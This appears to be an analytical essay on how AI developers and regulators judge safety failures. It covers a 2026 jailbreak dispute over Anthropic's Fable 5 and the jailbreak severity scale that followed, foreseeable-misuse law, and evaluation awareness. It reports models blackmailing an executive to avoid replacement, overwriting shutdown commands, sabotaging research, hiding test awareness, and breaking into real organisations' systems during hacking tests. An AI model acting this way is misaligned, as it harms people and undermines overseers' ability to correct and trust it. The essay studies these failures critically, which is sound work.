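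Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He did cite legal powers, and the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two, one over emerging technologies essential to national security and one over goods that foreign military intelligence services might obtain. The firm found no precedent for using these powers to require a licence for every foreign person regardless of country. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

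The government did not publish the order, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out that the government had not explained why it singled out Anthropic. Most of the government's case therefore comes from unnamed people speaking to reporters. They told Axios that Amazon had got access to parts of Mythos that threatened national security. An official said other companies' models did not pose the same threat because none had reached the level of Mythos.

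Officials also objected to Anthropic's conduct. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), one official says the company knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. A source familiar with the administration's thinking says Anthropic at first refused to treat the finding as a real issue. A source close to Anthropic denies that it refused to fix anything, and the company says the government explicitly approved the release.

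The technical part of the government's case deserves more credit than it often received. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using hacking abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to release widely. An official who learned that someone had bypassed the safeguards could not tell from a few examples what else the method might unlock.

Anthropic's same-day reply, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), calls the finding a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak." It says the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and that the flaws the model found were minor, already known, and within reach of other public models without any bypass. It adds that thousands of hours of testing before the launch had produced no universal jailbreak. It also argues that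 every developer's safeguards are open to narrow jailbreaks, as Anthropic had said when it released Fable 5, so recalling models over them would halt new releases across the industry if the same standard applied to everyone.

At the end of the month, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had identified the same vulnerabilities in tests. The post also disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability, a fact missing from the June 12 statement. Every model that Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models.

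The post divides jailbreaks into minor, narrow harmful and universal ones. Minor jailbreaks reach only into the safety margin, and Anthropic placed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far in this group. The Amazon finding, which Anthropic had called narrow on June 12, now ranked one step below "narrow harmful".

Some outsiders agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with what the report contained. She thought the researchers had asked questions that people defending a system normally ask. Other security experts told the administration in an open letter that leading models from other companies had the same issue.

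On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners. Wingrove and Metz (2026) note in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that he left Fable 5 restricted. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but Anthropic protects it mainly by choosing who can use it, so a way past Fable 5's classifiers mattered less there. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again on July 1. In return Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on procedures for future models and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

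Anthropic says it trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. According to Anthropic, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) quotes a US official who said that CAISI and the National Security Agency had found Anthropic's first changes inadequate and prompted further fixes. Both accounts could be true, since safeguards can be very strong overall and still miss the one technique that the government wanted blocked. The new classifier also wrongly blocks routine coding requests more often.

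Anthropic had better evidence than the government about how dangerous the finding was. It named the models it had tested, and people with access to Amazon's report could repeat the comparison, whereas the government published no tests. However, Anthropic did not show that its safeguards had worked. By its own account, they should have blocked the request, if only out of caution, but they let it through. The company treated the failure as less severe, but it had no grounds for relabelling it as a pass and did not quite claim that it was one.

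Later testing gives Anthropic some further support. FAR.AI, a safety non-profit, tried to jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards held. But FAR.AI published the results in late July, after Anthropic added the new classifier, so they are weak evidence about the safeguards that Amazon's researchers got past in June.

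The classification does only moderately well on the four checks. Anthropic had said at launch that it expected narrow jailbreaks, so it did not invent the distinction to deal with Amazon's report. But neither Anthropic nor the government had written down how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a recall. An outsider with the report could check whether other models found the same flaws, but would have had no written standard for deciding what should follow from the result.

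### A severity score with a floor

Anthropic responded to this gap with a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale is based on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. Anthropic published the details in early July. CJS scores a jailbreak on four axes.

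| Axis | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts | Gives attackers little that existing tools do not |
| Breadth | Works for many kinds of attack | Works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs little skill and works within a try or two | Needs expert prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | Already public | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

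The scorer adds the four scores and converts the total into a level: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) or 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated level 0. Anthropic's examples include a public prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, rated level 4, and a database attack of the kind found in common tutorials, rated level 0 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

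Reviewers may raise the calculated level, but nobody may lower it. They might raise it, for instance, if the jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with other known problems. This is a good rule for a company that rates its own failures, because it stops the company from making them look less severe. Its bias is the opposite of that in a review that rechecks only bad results, which tends to make the results look better.

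The rule still leaves reviewers discretion in the earlier steps. A reviewer who cannot reduce level 2 to level 1 can decide that the capability gain was zero, which makes the other three axes irrelevant. The result depends almost entirely on which tools the reviewer compares the jailbroken model with.

Anthropic shows this with three of its hypothetical cases, in which someone jailbreaks a model and it finds Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used Java logging component. The model's behaviour is essentially the same in each case. Two of the cases are set in December 2021, when the flaw became public, and no other tool can find it, so they score highly for capability gain. The third is set today, when every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is at level 0.

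The argument for measuring harm in this way is strong. A jailbreak matters to a potential victim if it makes an attack more likely, and an attacker gains almost nothing from a difficult trick that reproduces the output of a free scanner. Security staff have limited time, and rating every bypass as serious would make the dangerous ones harder to find. Blocking also hinders defenders, who need to find flaws before they can fix them. A classifier that stops them from doing what attackers can do elsewhere may leave everybody worse off.

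Rating a jailbreak by comparing it with what other models allow can hide a growing danger. Suppose a jailbreak of one company's model is at level 3 because no other model can do what it unlocks. Three months later, a competitor releases a model that does the same thing for anyone who asks. The jailbreak falls to level 0, although the first model's safeguards are no better and the public is in more danger. If every developer compares its failures with what its competitors allow, every failure can be at level 0 while the industry becomes less safe. A developer's own models can also lower a jailbreak's level. Anthropic named eight models that could reproduce the exploit demonstration from the Amazon finding, and five of them were its own.

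A known flaw is also a poor test of what a jailbreak can unlock. Log4Shell is probably in a present-day model's training data, so a jailbreak that makes the model point out the flaw may unlock little more than recall. The same jailbreak might also unlock a search for undiscovered flaws, but a test on Log4Shell would not show this. The Amazon finding has the same limitation, because Anthropic described the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it reviewed as already known. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its published comparison with weaker models cannot establish that by itself, because weaker models can match a stronger one on an easy task without matching it on a hard one.

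The scale seems reasonable for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, but unsuitable for measuring whether the safeguards work. To measure that, a developer should also report how often the safeguards failed to block what they were meant to block, including cases that competitors' models would have allowed.

Even this is difficult for Fable 5, because the rule about what to block depends on a comparison with other tools. Anthropic counts finding vulnerabilities as a high-risk activity that the classifiers should stop if other widely available models cannot easily find them. If other models or tools can already find them, it puts the activity in a low-risk group, much of which it would prefer to allow. The same request can therefore move from high-risk to low-risk when a competitor releases a better model.

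The exploit demonstration in Amazon's report is harder to classify. Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk, with no exception for exploits that other models can write. A brief demonstration may not count as exploit development, and defenders use such demonstrations to confirm that a flaw is real. But Anthropic does not explain when a demonstration does count, and if this one does, the label "minor" understated the severity of the jailbreak that produced it.

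0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* uses the comparison with other models quite differently from Anthropic's scale. It rates techniques from 0 to 10, and a quarter of the score is the share of tested vendors whose models the technique affects. All else being equal, a technique that works against all five tested vendors scores two points more than one that works against only one of them. Anthropic looks at what other models can do and 0DIN at whether the same technique defeats them, so the two systems don't measure quite the same thing. Still, a weakness shared across the industry tends to make a jailbreak look less serious on Anthropic's scale and more serious on 0DIN's.

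Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that the CJS scale's four axes do not capture how much more dangerous the same jailbreak is in a model that controls live computer systems than in a customer service chatbot. It also argues that outsiders are unlikely to trust a scale that AI companies maintain for their own models. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave reports from experience that laboratories listen to people who send them jailbreaks but dispute how severe the jailbreaks are.

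By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding involved no capability gain, which would put it at level 0. Anthropic wrote the scale after the dispute, and the scale supports its side. That does not make the scale wrong, but its rating of this finding should carry little weight. The scale will be more useful for later jailbreaks, because Anthropic will be bound by a rule it published before seeing them. The industry seems to be moving in the same direction. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, proposed its own rating system, which grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment.

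### Misuse that a developer should expect

Product safety law gives less weight to whether the user broke the rules than to whether the manufacturer should have expected the misuse. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), an American appeals court held that carmakers must take reasonable care to protect people in collisions because collisions are foreseeable, even though they are not part of a car's intended use. Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse frees a manufacturer from liability only if it was the sole cause of the harm and was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it.

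European law has a similar principle. The EU's AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must assess the risks of both intended use and such misuse. They cannot leave a failure out of the assessment merely because the instructions prohibited the use that caused it. The EU's new product liability directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Courts applying it must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use, and its recitals extend this to some misuse, including the predictable behaviour of children.

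These rules have limits. The AI Act's duty to assess foreseeable misuse applies to high-risk systems, which do not automatically include general chatbots. Not all conceivable misuse is foreseeable, and a provider who has foreseen a danger usually has to take reasonable measures against it rather than eliminate it.

Foreseeability complicates the case for declaring a scope in advance. Anthropic warned that people would find narrow jailbreaks in Fable 5, which makes its later classification more credible because it drew the distinction before it saw the result. But the warning also shows that Anthropic foresaw the jailbreaks. A developer that declares a scope in advance can show that it did not move the line afterwards, but it cannot also claim that the failure was a surprise. It must still show that the line was reasonable.

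OpenAI's defence in the Raine lawsuit has this difficulty. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the product was defective, that the company had failed to warn of its dangers, and that the chatbot had encouraged their son's suicidal thinking instead of getting him to safety.

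In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Raine's death. It argued that, to the extent anything could be called a cause, Raine's misuse of the product was at least part of it. It also called his use unauthorised, unintended and unforeseeable. It pointed out that its terms barred under-18s from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and barred everyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI also said that Raine had been at risk long before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI would have to support these claims with evidence.

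The terms of use are good evidence that the use was unauthorised, but not that it was unforeseeable. They may even suggest that it was foreseeable, since a company that forbids people to use its product for self-harm has evidently thought of the possibility. The 100 referrals help OpenAI to argue that its safeguards were working, but they also suggest that its system had repeatedly detected the danger. According to the family's complaint, OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of Raine's messages for self-harm content while the conversations were still going on.

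OpenAI's argument about causation is separate and may be stronger. A court could find that the misuse was foreseeable and still decide that the chatbot did not cause the death, or that OpenAI had taken reasonable precautions. One teenager's case also cannot show how often such conversations occur. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users, or about 1.2 million of some 800 million at the time, have conversations that include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The estimate came six months after Raine's death, so it does not establish what the company knew in April, but it would make it very hard to call later cases like his unforeseeable.

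## When a test is called unrealistic

A reviewer who cannot blame the user for a failure can still argue that the test was too unrealistic to reveal much about ordinary use. The reviewer may mean that the situation is rare, that the tester left the model no good option, or that the model could tell it was being tested. These complaints have different implications for how to interpret the failure.

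Consider again the invented office test, where the model may use only one folder. Suppose that when someone has left a payroll file unprotected in a neighboring folder, the model opens it in 10% of runs. If one real job in 100,000 involves such a file, a model that does five million jobs a day will come across 50 of them and open five. Because the situation is rare, we should expect five incidents a day instead of 500,000, and it may make sense to fix something else first. But the failures should still be counted, because the model fails 10% of the time when the situation arises.

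Now suppose the tester hides the invoices in the forbidden folder, stops the model from messaging anyone, and warns it that the company will collapse unless it finishes by noon. The model can only break the rule or fail at its job. This contrived version measures whether the model will break the rule under pressure when it can't otherwise do its job, not how often it breaks the rule at work. The failures are real evidence of how the model behaves under these conditions, and the tester should describe them that way.

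Finally, the model might write in its reasoning that the payroll file looks planted. This is a sign of *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is probably in a test. The model may then behave better because it expects someone to check, or worse because it thinks no real payroll is at stake. The measured failure rate could therefore be too low or too high, and we can't tell which from the awareness alone.

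### The blackmail experiments

All three complaints apply to the experiments in *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in 2025. Researchers gave 16 models from several developers the role of "Alex", an assistant that reads and sends email at a fictional company. In the main version, they instructed the model in its system prompt to serve American interests. The model learned from the emails that the company was adopting a more global strategy, that an executive named Kyle would replace Alex that day with a system aligned with the new strategy, and that Kyle was having an affair.

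The researchers deliberately limited the models' other options. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. The researchers also kept revising the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave, though no prompt told a model to blackmail anyone.

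They ran each model 100 times in each version. The table gives the share of runs with blackmail for seven of the models.

| Model | Conflicting goal and replacement | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0% | about 0% |

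No model blackmailed Kyle in a control version with neither a conflicting goal nor a threat of replacement, so the models were not simply using any secret they found. But the blackmail rates for GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 fell sharply when the researchers removed the conflicting goal, which means that neither model has a single rate that applies across situations.

Anthropic listed most of the objections itself. It knew of no such case in real use and did not expect the scenarios to be common. It acknowledged that it had forced a choice between failure and harm, and that it had placed the important facts unusually close together. This may have caused a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which the model uses the affair because details in a story usually matter to the plot. Accepting these objections doesn't require relabeling any run, because Claude Opus 4 did write the threats in 96 of 100 runs.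 That rate was not an estimate of how often it would do so in an office.

The researchers also tested evaluation awareness by telling Claude Opus 4 that it was either in an evaluation or in real use and asking it to decide which before acting. In 500 runs, it concluded that it was in a test 324 times and used blackmail in 21 of those runs (6.5%). It concluded that the situation was real 107 times and used blackmail in 59 of those (55.1%). In the other 69 runs, it did not commit to either conclusion.

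If *q* is the share of runs in which a model thinks it is in a test, *a* is its failure rate in those runs, and *b* is its failure rate in the rest, then

measured rate = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b*.

In the 431 runs where Claude Opus 4 stated a belief either way, *q* was about 75% and the combined rate was 18.6%. If its stated beliefs were genuine and caused the difference, the relevant rate is 55.1%, and the combined rate understates the problem by a factor of three. When *a* is larger than *b*, the combined rate overstates the problem.

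There are reasons to doubt the size of this effect. Anthropic warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour. The researchers also did not assign the beliefs at random, so something else about a run could have led to both the verdict "real" and the blackmail. Asking the question also made a large difference. Even if Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed in all 69 undecided runs, the overall rate would have been 30%, far below the 86% or 96% without the question. Perhaps any prompt that makes the model reason before acting would reduce blackmail.

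### The sceptics' comparison with talking apes

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) make the most thorough case for discounting such results. They examine research on *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers do not want. They take the danger seriously but argue that the evidence is too weak for strong claims either way.

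They compare this research to attempts to teach apes sign language in the 1960s and 1970s. Researchers were excited when a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, but they did not work out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed. He found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim, and that Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was made up of repeated demands for an orange.

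Summerfield and colleagues see a similar reliance on anecdote in AI research. According to a much-repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a test meant to keep bots out. People who retell the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing.

Critics also object to missing controls. One study of cheating at chess counted unexpected moves as attempts to hack the game, although an ordinary bad move would look the same. Other studies told models to underperform and then presented the results as a warning to governments, though they may only have shown that models follow instructions.

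Their third objection is that the scenarios are loaded. Few people would worry about a model that wavers when given contradictory instructions about which of two desserts to recommend, but researchers who put the same contradiction into a story about shutdown get an alarming headline. In the blackmail study, the prompts blocked other solutions and put the model under strong pressure. The model may also have been playing a role, and playing a gangster convincingly doesn't make an actor likely to hurt anyone in real life.

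A later remark by a member of Anthropic's alignment team supports the suspicion that the blackmail exercise was designed partly to be dramatic. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes the team member as saying that its point was to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people". A vivid test can still be sound, but designers with this aim have a reason to prefer the more alarming of two scenarios.

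The criticism that the evidence is anecdotal does not apply well to the blackmail experiments, which had 100 runs per model, published code and a control version. Summerfield and colleagues themselves say that not every criticism applies to every study. They compare a single bad act by a model to a tennis player wrongly calling one ball out, which could be cheating or a mistake. One model's 96 blackmail attempts in 100 runs are harder to explain as mistakes.

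The dessert comparison is also weaker than it looks. Neither dessert hurts anyone, so it doesn't matter which one the model picks. A safe model should refuse to blackmail people however badly its instructions conflict, and the test checks whether the harm is enough to stop the model. Adding a harmless version would still be useful, because it would show how readily the model takes whatever course of action a prompt sets up.

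There is some evidence that models treat these scenarios as stories. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a related sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They think the model read the prompt as the opening of a drama and behaved as fictional AIs often do. Training an experimental model on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about well-behaved AIs cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The researchers used the role-play explanation to find a remedy rather than to excuse the failures.

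Role-playing would be a poor excuse in any case, because a model that plays Alex with a working email account really sends the threat. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a real incident in which an autonomous coding agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code, to try to change his mind. One incident cannot establish a rate, but it makes coercion by an AI agent harder to dismiss as something that happens only in contrived tests. Sceptics have a stronger case when they object to treating the rates from such tests as forecasts.

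### Apparent resistance to shutdown

An explanation for a failure is more convincing when someone has tested it. Palisade Research, a non-profit, asked models to work through maths problems and told them partway through to let themselves be shut down. Some models overwrote the shutdown command, sometimes even when explicitly told not to. Many people took this as a sign of self-preservation.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, two researchers at Google DeepMind, suspected that the models interfered with the shutdown because of their instructions. The models had been told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but it wasn't clear which took priority. In a 2025 follow-up, the researchers changed the instructions to say that the shutdown did, and the models they tested stopped interfering with it.

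The researchers attributed the models' behavior to confusion and predicted that clearer instructions would stop the interference. This prediction could have failed, since a model determined to keep running should have interfered at least sometimes under those instructions. They arrived at the explanation only after seeing Palisade's results, so it fails the check on timing. That matters less here than usual, because they tested the explanation on new runs, and anyone with access to the models can repeat the experiment.

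The follow-up changed the recorded cause of the failures but not their number, since the models had still disabled the shutdown. Real users often write ambiguous instructions, and a model that responds by disabling its own shutdown has chosen the more dangerous interpretation. The experiment also covers only the models and prompts the two researchers tried.

Anthropic ran a similar check on the blackmail scenario, with a less comforting result. When it added an instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage, Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%. Unclear instructions may explain some of the original failures, but they can hardly explain the 37% of runs in which the model did what the prompt had forbidden.

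### Models that recognise the test

Newer Claude models almost never blackmail anyone in these scenarios, but they are also better at spotting a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, voiced suspicion that it was being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment. Anthropic still judged the model safe, but treated the remarks as an urgent sign that its scenarios needed to be more realistic. Apollo Research, an outside tester, was more cautious and could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception, according to Dataconomy's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 flags its own AI safety tests* (2025).

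Researchers can investigate how a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behavior by finding patterns of internal activity linked to suspicion and weakening them while the model runs. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that when Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model voiced suspicion much less and in some cases misbehaved more. Lynch and colleagues report that in later work on the original blackmail scenario, the same kind of intervention raised the model's blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%.

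The perfect score therefore depended partly on the model recognising the test. But 7% is still far below the 79% that Claude Sonnet 4 reached in the main version of the experiment, so most of the improvement is probably real, unless the intervention left much of the suspicion in place. The intervention may also remove something useful, because one of the weakened patterns represented "fake or suspicious content" and an email assistant should be suspicious of some emails.

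Training that reduces misbehaviour can also make a model more aware that it is being tested. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a digest of research papers, describes training that cut covert misbehaviour by OpenAI's o4-mini from 8.7% to 0.3%, while the share of runs in which the model voiced suspicion rose from 0.9% to 5.5%. This rise is too small to explain the whole fall in misbehaviour, but the model may not voice every suspicion it has.

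By 2026, models' silence about being tested had become a problem too. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being in a test less often than its predecessor, but Anthropic reported in the system card that the model could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so. Weakening the model's internal signs of awareness made it modestly more cooperative with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and had little effect on other tests. A drop in how often a model mentions being tested is therefore poor evidence that a test has become more convincing.

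Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a way to look for unspoken suspicion. One copy of a model is trained to describe the model's internal activity in words so that another copy can accurately reconstruct the activity from the description. In some blackmail test runs that the model passed without voicing suspicion, the descriptions referred to a "constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

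In a test of destructive actions during coding, the method found signs in 16% of cases that the model was aware of being tested, although the model never said so. The method found such signs in 26% of cases on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and in under 1% of ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to share them. Anthropic cautions that the method's descriptions are sometimes wrong and can invent details, and nobody can directly observe what a model believes. The large gap between tests and ordinary use is better evidence of awareness than any single description, though coding tasks differ from ordinary conversations in other ways.

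Awareness could also make a model look worse than it is. In one of the simulations that Lynch and colleagues ran in 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a research project in 11 of 20 runs. It also voiced suspicion more often than any other model, and it may have treated the exercise as a game. But it sabotaged the project in seven of the 12 runs in which it voiced suspicion and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to mean much.

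Even if it did, the developer could not safely ignore the sabotage, because a model in real use can wrongly conclude that nothing around it is real. Models made this mistake in 2026, when they broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

### Whether passes get the same discount

If evaluation awareness makes failures unreliable, it makes passes unreliable too. Suppose the model in the office test fails 20 of 200 runs, and says it suspects a test in 80 runs, including five of the failures. A reviewer who drops only those five failures because the model was suspicious lowers the failure rate from 10% to 7.7% (15 of 195). Dropping all 80 suspicious runs for the same reason raises it to 12.5% (15 of 120).

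Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* discounts the model's good results in one set of tests. Anthropic ran the model, released in October 2025, through scenarios that tempted it to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. The model behaved almost perfectly, but Anthropic declined to publish the full results because the model had often said it suspected a test. Anthropic added that poor results would still have been concerning.

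There is good reason to treat passes and failures differently when a model may have recognised the test. Suppose a safe model passes 99% of the time, and an unsafe model passes 95% of the time because it usually recognises the test. A pass is then very weak evidence of safety, because it is almost equally likely from either model, while a failure is five times as likely from the unsafe one. This reasoning doesn't hold if safe models also fail often, for instance because they think they are helping to write a thriller, so such explanations are worth testing by experiment.

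Anthropic was less careful with the few failures. It wrote that a "handful of edge cases" looked potentially consistent with the model misunderstanding the scenario, but it didn't give a count or describe any experiment to test that explanation.

Anthropic relied on these passes more heavily in May 2026. Its *Teaching Claude why* reported that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards had perfect scores on the test, meaning that they never blackmailed anyone, compared with a 96% blackmail rate for Claude Opus 4. The first of these models was Haiku 4.5, whose results Anthropic had declined to publish in full because it did not trust them.

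There was another reason to discount Claude Sonnet 4.5's score. Kutasov and colleagues disclosed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were the only released models that Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling the test. Such training can fix the tested behaviour without fixing much else. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The later models' scores are therefore better evidence of progress. But the researchers caution that a score of 0% applies only to their current tests. The day before they published, Anthropic had also released its evidence that a model can suspect the blackmail test is staged without saying so.

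Some testers have declined to treat a pass as conclusive. Apollo Research saw so much evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not reach a formal assessment in the time it had. UK AISI tested the realism of its simulation by running tasks from real use through it. Models could not reliably tell the copies from the originals, but the safety scenarios AISI built with the same tools remained somewhat recognisable. AISI found no sabotage of research by three Claude models but called this only encouraging initial evidence, partly because a sophisticated model might hold off on sabotage until it was confident of success.

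## The 2026 intrusions during cybersecurity tests

In 2026, four Claude models broke into outsiders' computers during cybersecurity tests. Two were on the live internet but concluded that nothing around them was real, a suspicion that had been correct for the models in the blackmail tests. The other two mistook real organisations for part of an exercise. Anthropic first attributed the intrusions mainly to the test setup. Six weeks later, after experiments on the recorded runs, it also attributed them to the models.

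The tests were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a piece of secret text, the flag. An outside company, Irregular, built the environments. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but did not limit where they could look for the flag. The models did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

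| Model | What upset the exercise | What the model did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target | Broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's details | It used up its computing allowance |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company had almost the same name as the fictional target | Copied user records and, in one run, deleted an account | It lost access |
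| Claude Mythos 5 | Its plan required a public registry of Python software | Published a malicious package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security firm's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | The target machine shut down after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's system | It recognised a real company and stopped |

### Two searches for intrusions

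Anthropic began looking for such cases on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into the AI platform Hugging Face. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It found three intrusions across six runs. It had made contact with two of the victims, and neither had noticed anything.

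The rate of six in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, is a poor guide to what a model does when it encounters a real system, because most of the runs presumably never encountered one. In a separate test, UK AISI deliberately gave models internet access, and Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

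The first search also missed the January intrusion by Opus 4.6. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR to examine, Anthropic found it in a batch with internet access that the search had overlooked. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. An automated first pass looked for signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The wider search found the same four intrusions and no others of similar or worse severity.

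The wider search found all four cases again, which is mildly reassuring, since a search with a 50% chance of catching each such case would find all four only one time in 16. But Anthropic already knew about the four when it ran the search, and "similar or worse" does not rule out milder cases. Anthropic had reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that models in recent internal tests exploited various faults in their test environments, though none compromised an outside system.

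### The July explanation

Anthropic described the first three intrusions as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A *harness* is the software that runs a model through a test. Anthropic reasoned that the models had been instructed to attack something and told that they could not reach the internet. Test environments often include realistic details, so a target that looked real could still be simulated. In its view, the models had therefore mistaken real systems for part of the test, "arguably reasonably". Anthropic also noted that its most recent model had stopped when it realised its target was real, which gave the company "cautious optimism".

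Anthropic changed the recorded cause of the failures, but it removed no run from the count and did not deny the damage. The new cause implied a different remedy. If the harness was at fault, the main task was to seal the test environments, whereas a fault in the models would also require different training. Anthropic did not fully excuse the models. It wrote that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever it believed, and promised more training on this.

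Even on the facts Anthropic published in July, the explanation did not fit every case. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the company's system was real, and it carried on. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but later reasoned again that it was in a simulation. Anthropic took that reasoning as a fair record of what the model believed.

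Five days later, UK AISI disclosed the intrusions from its own test and was more careful than Anthropic about the cause. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI's researchers said they were not yet sure when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. Anthropic later explained that it had limited its analysis because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Disclosing them quickly was reasonable, but Anthropic could have published the facts just as early and left the cause open.

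The British incident also weakened the argument that a faulty harness was to blame, because the internet connection was open on purpose. UK AISI had run one challenge 122 times across several models and catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

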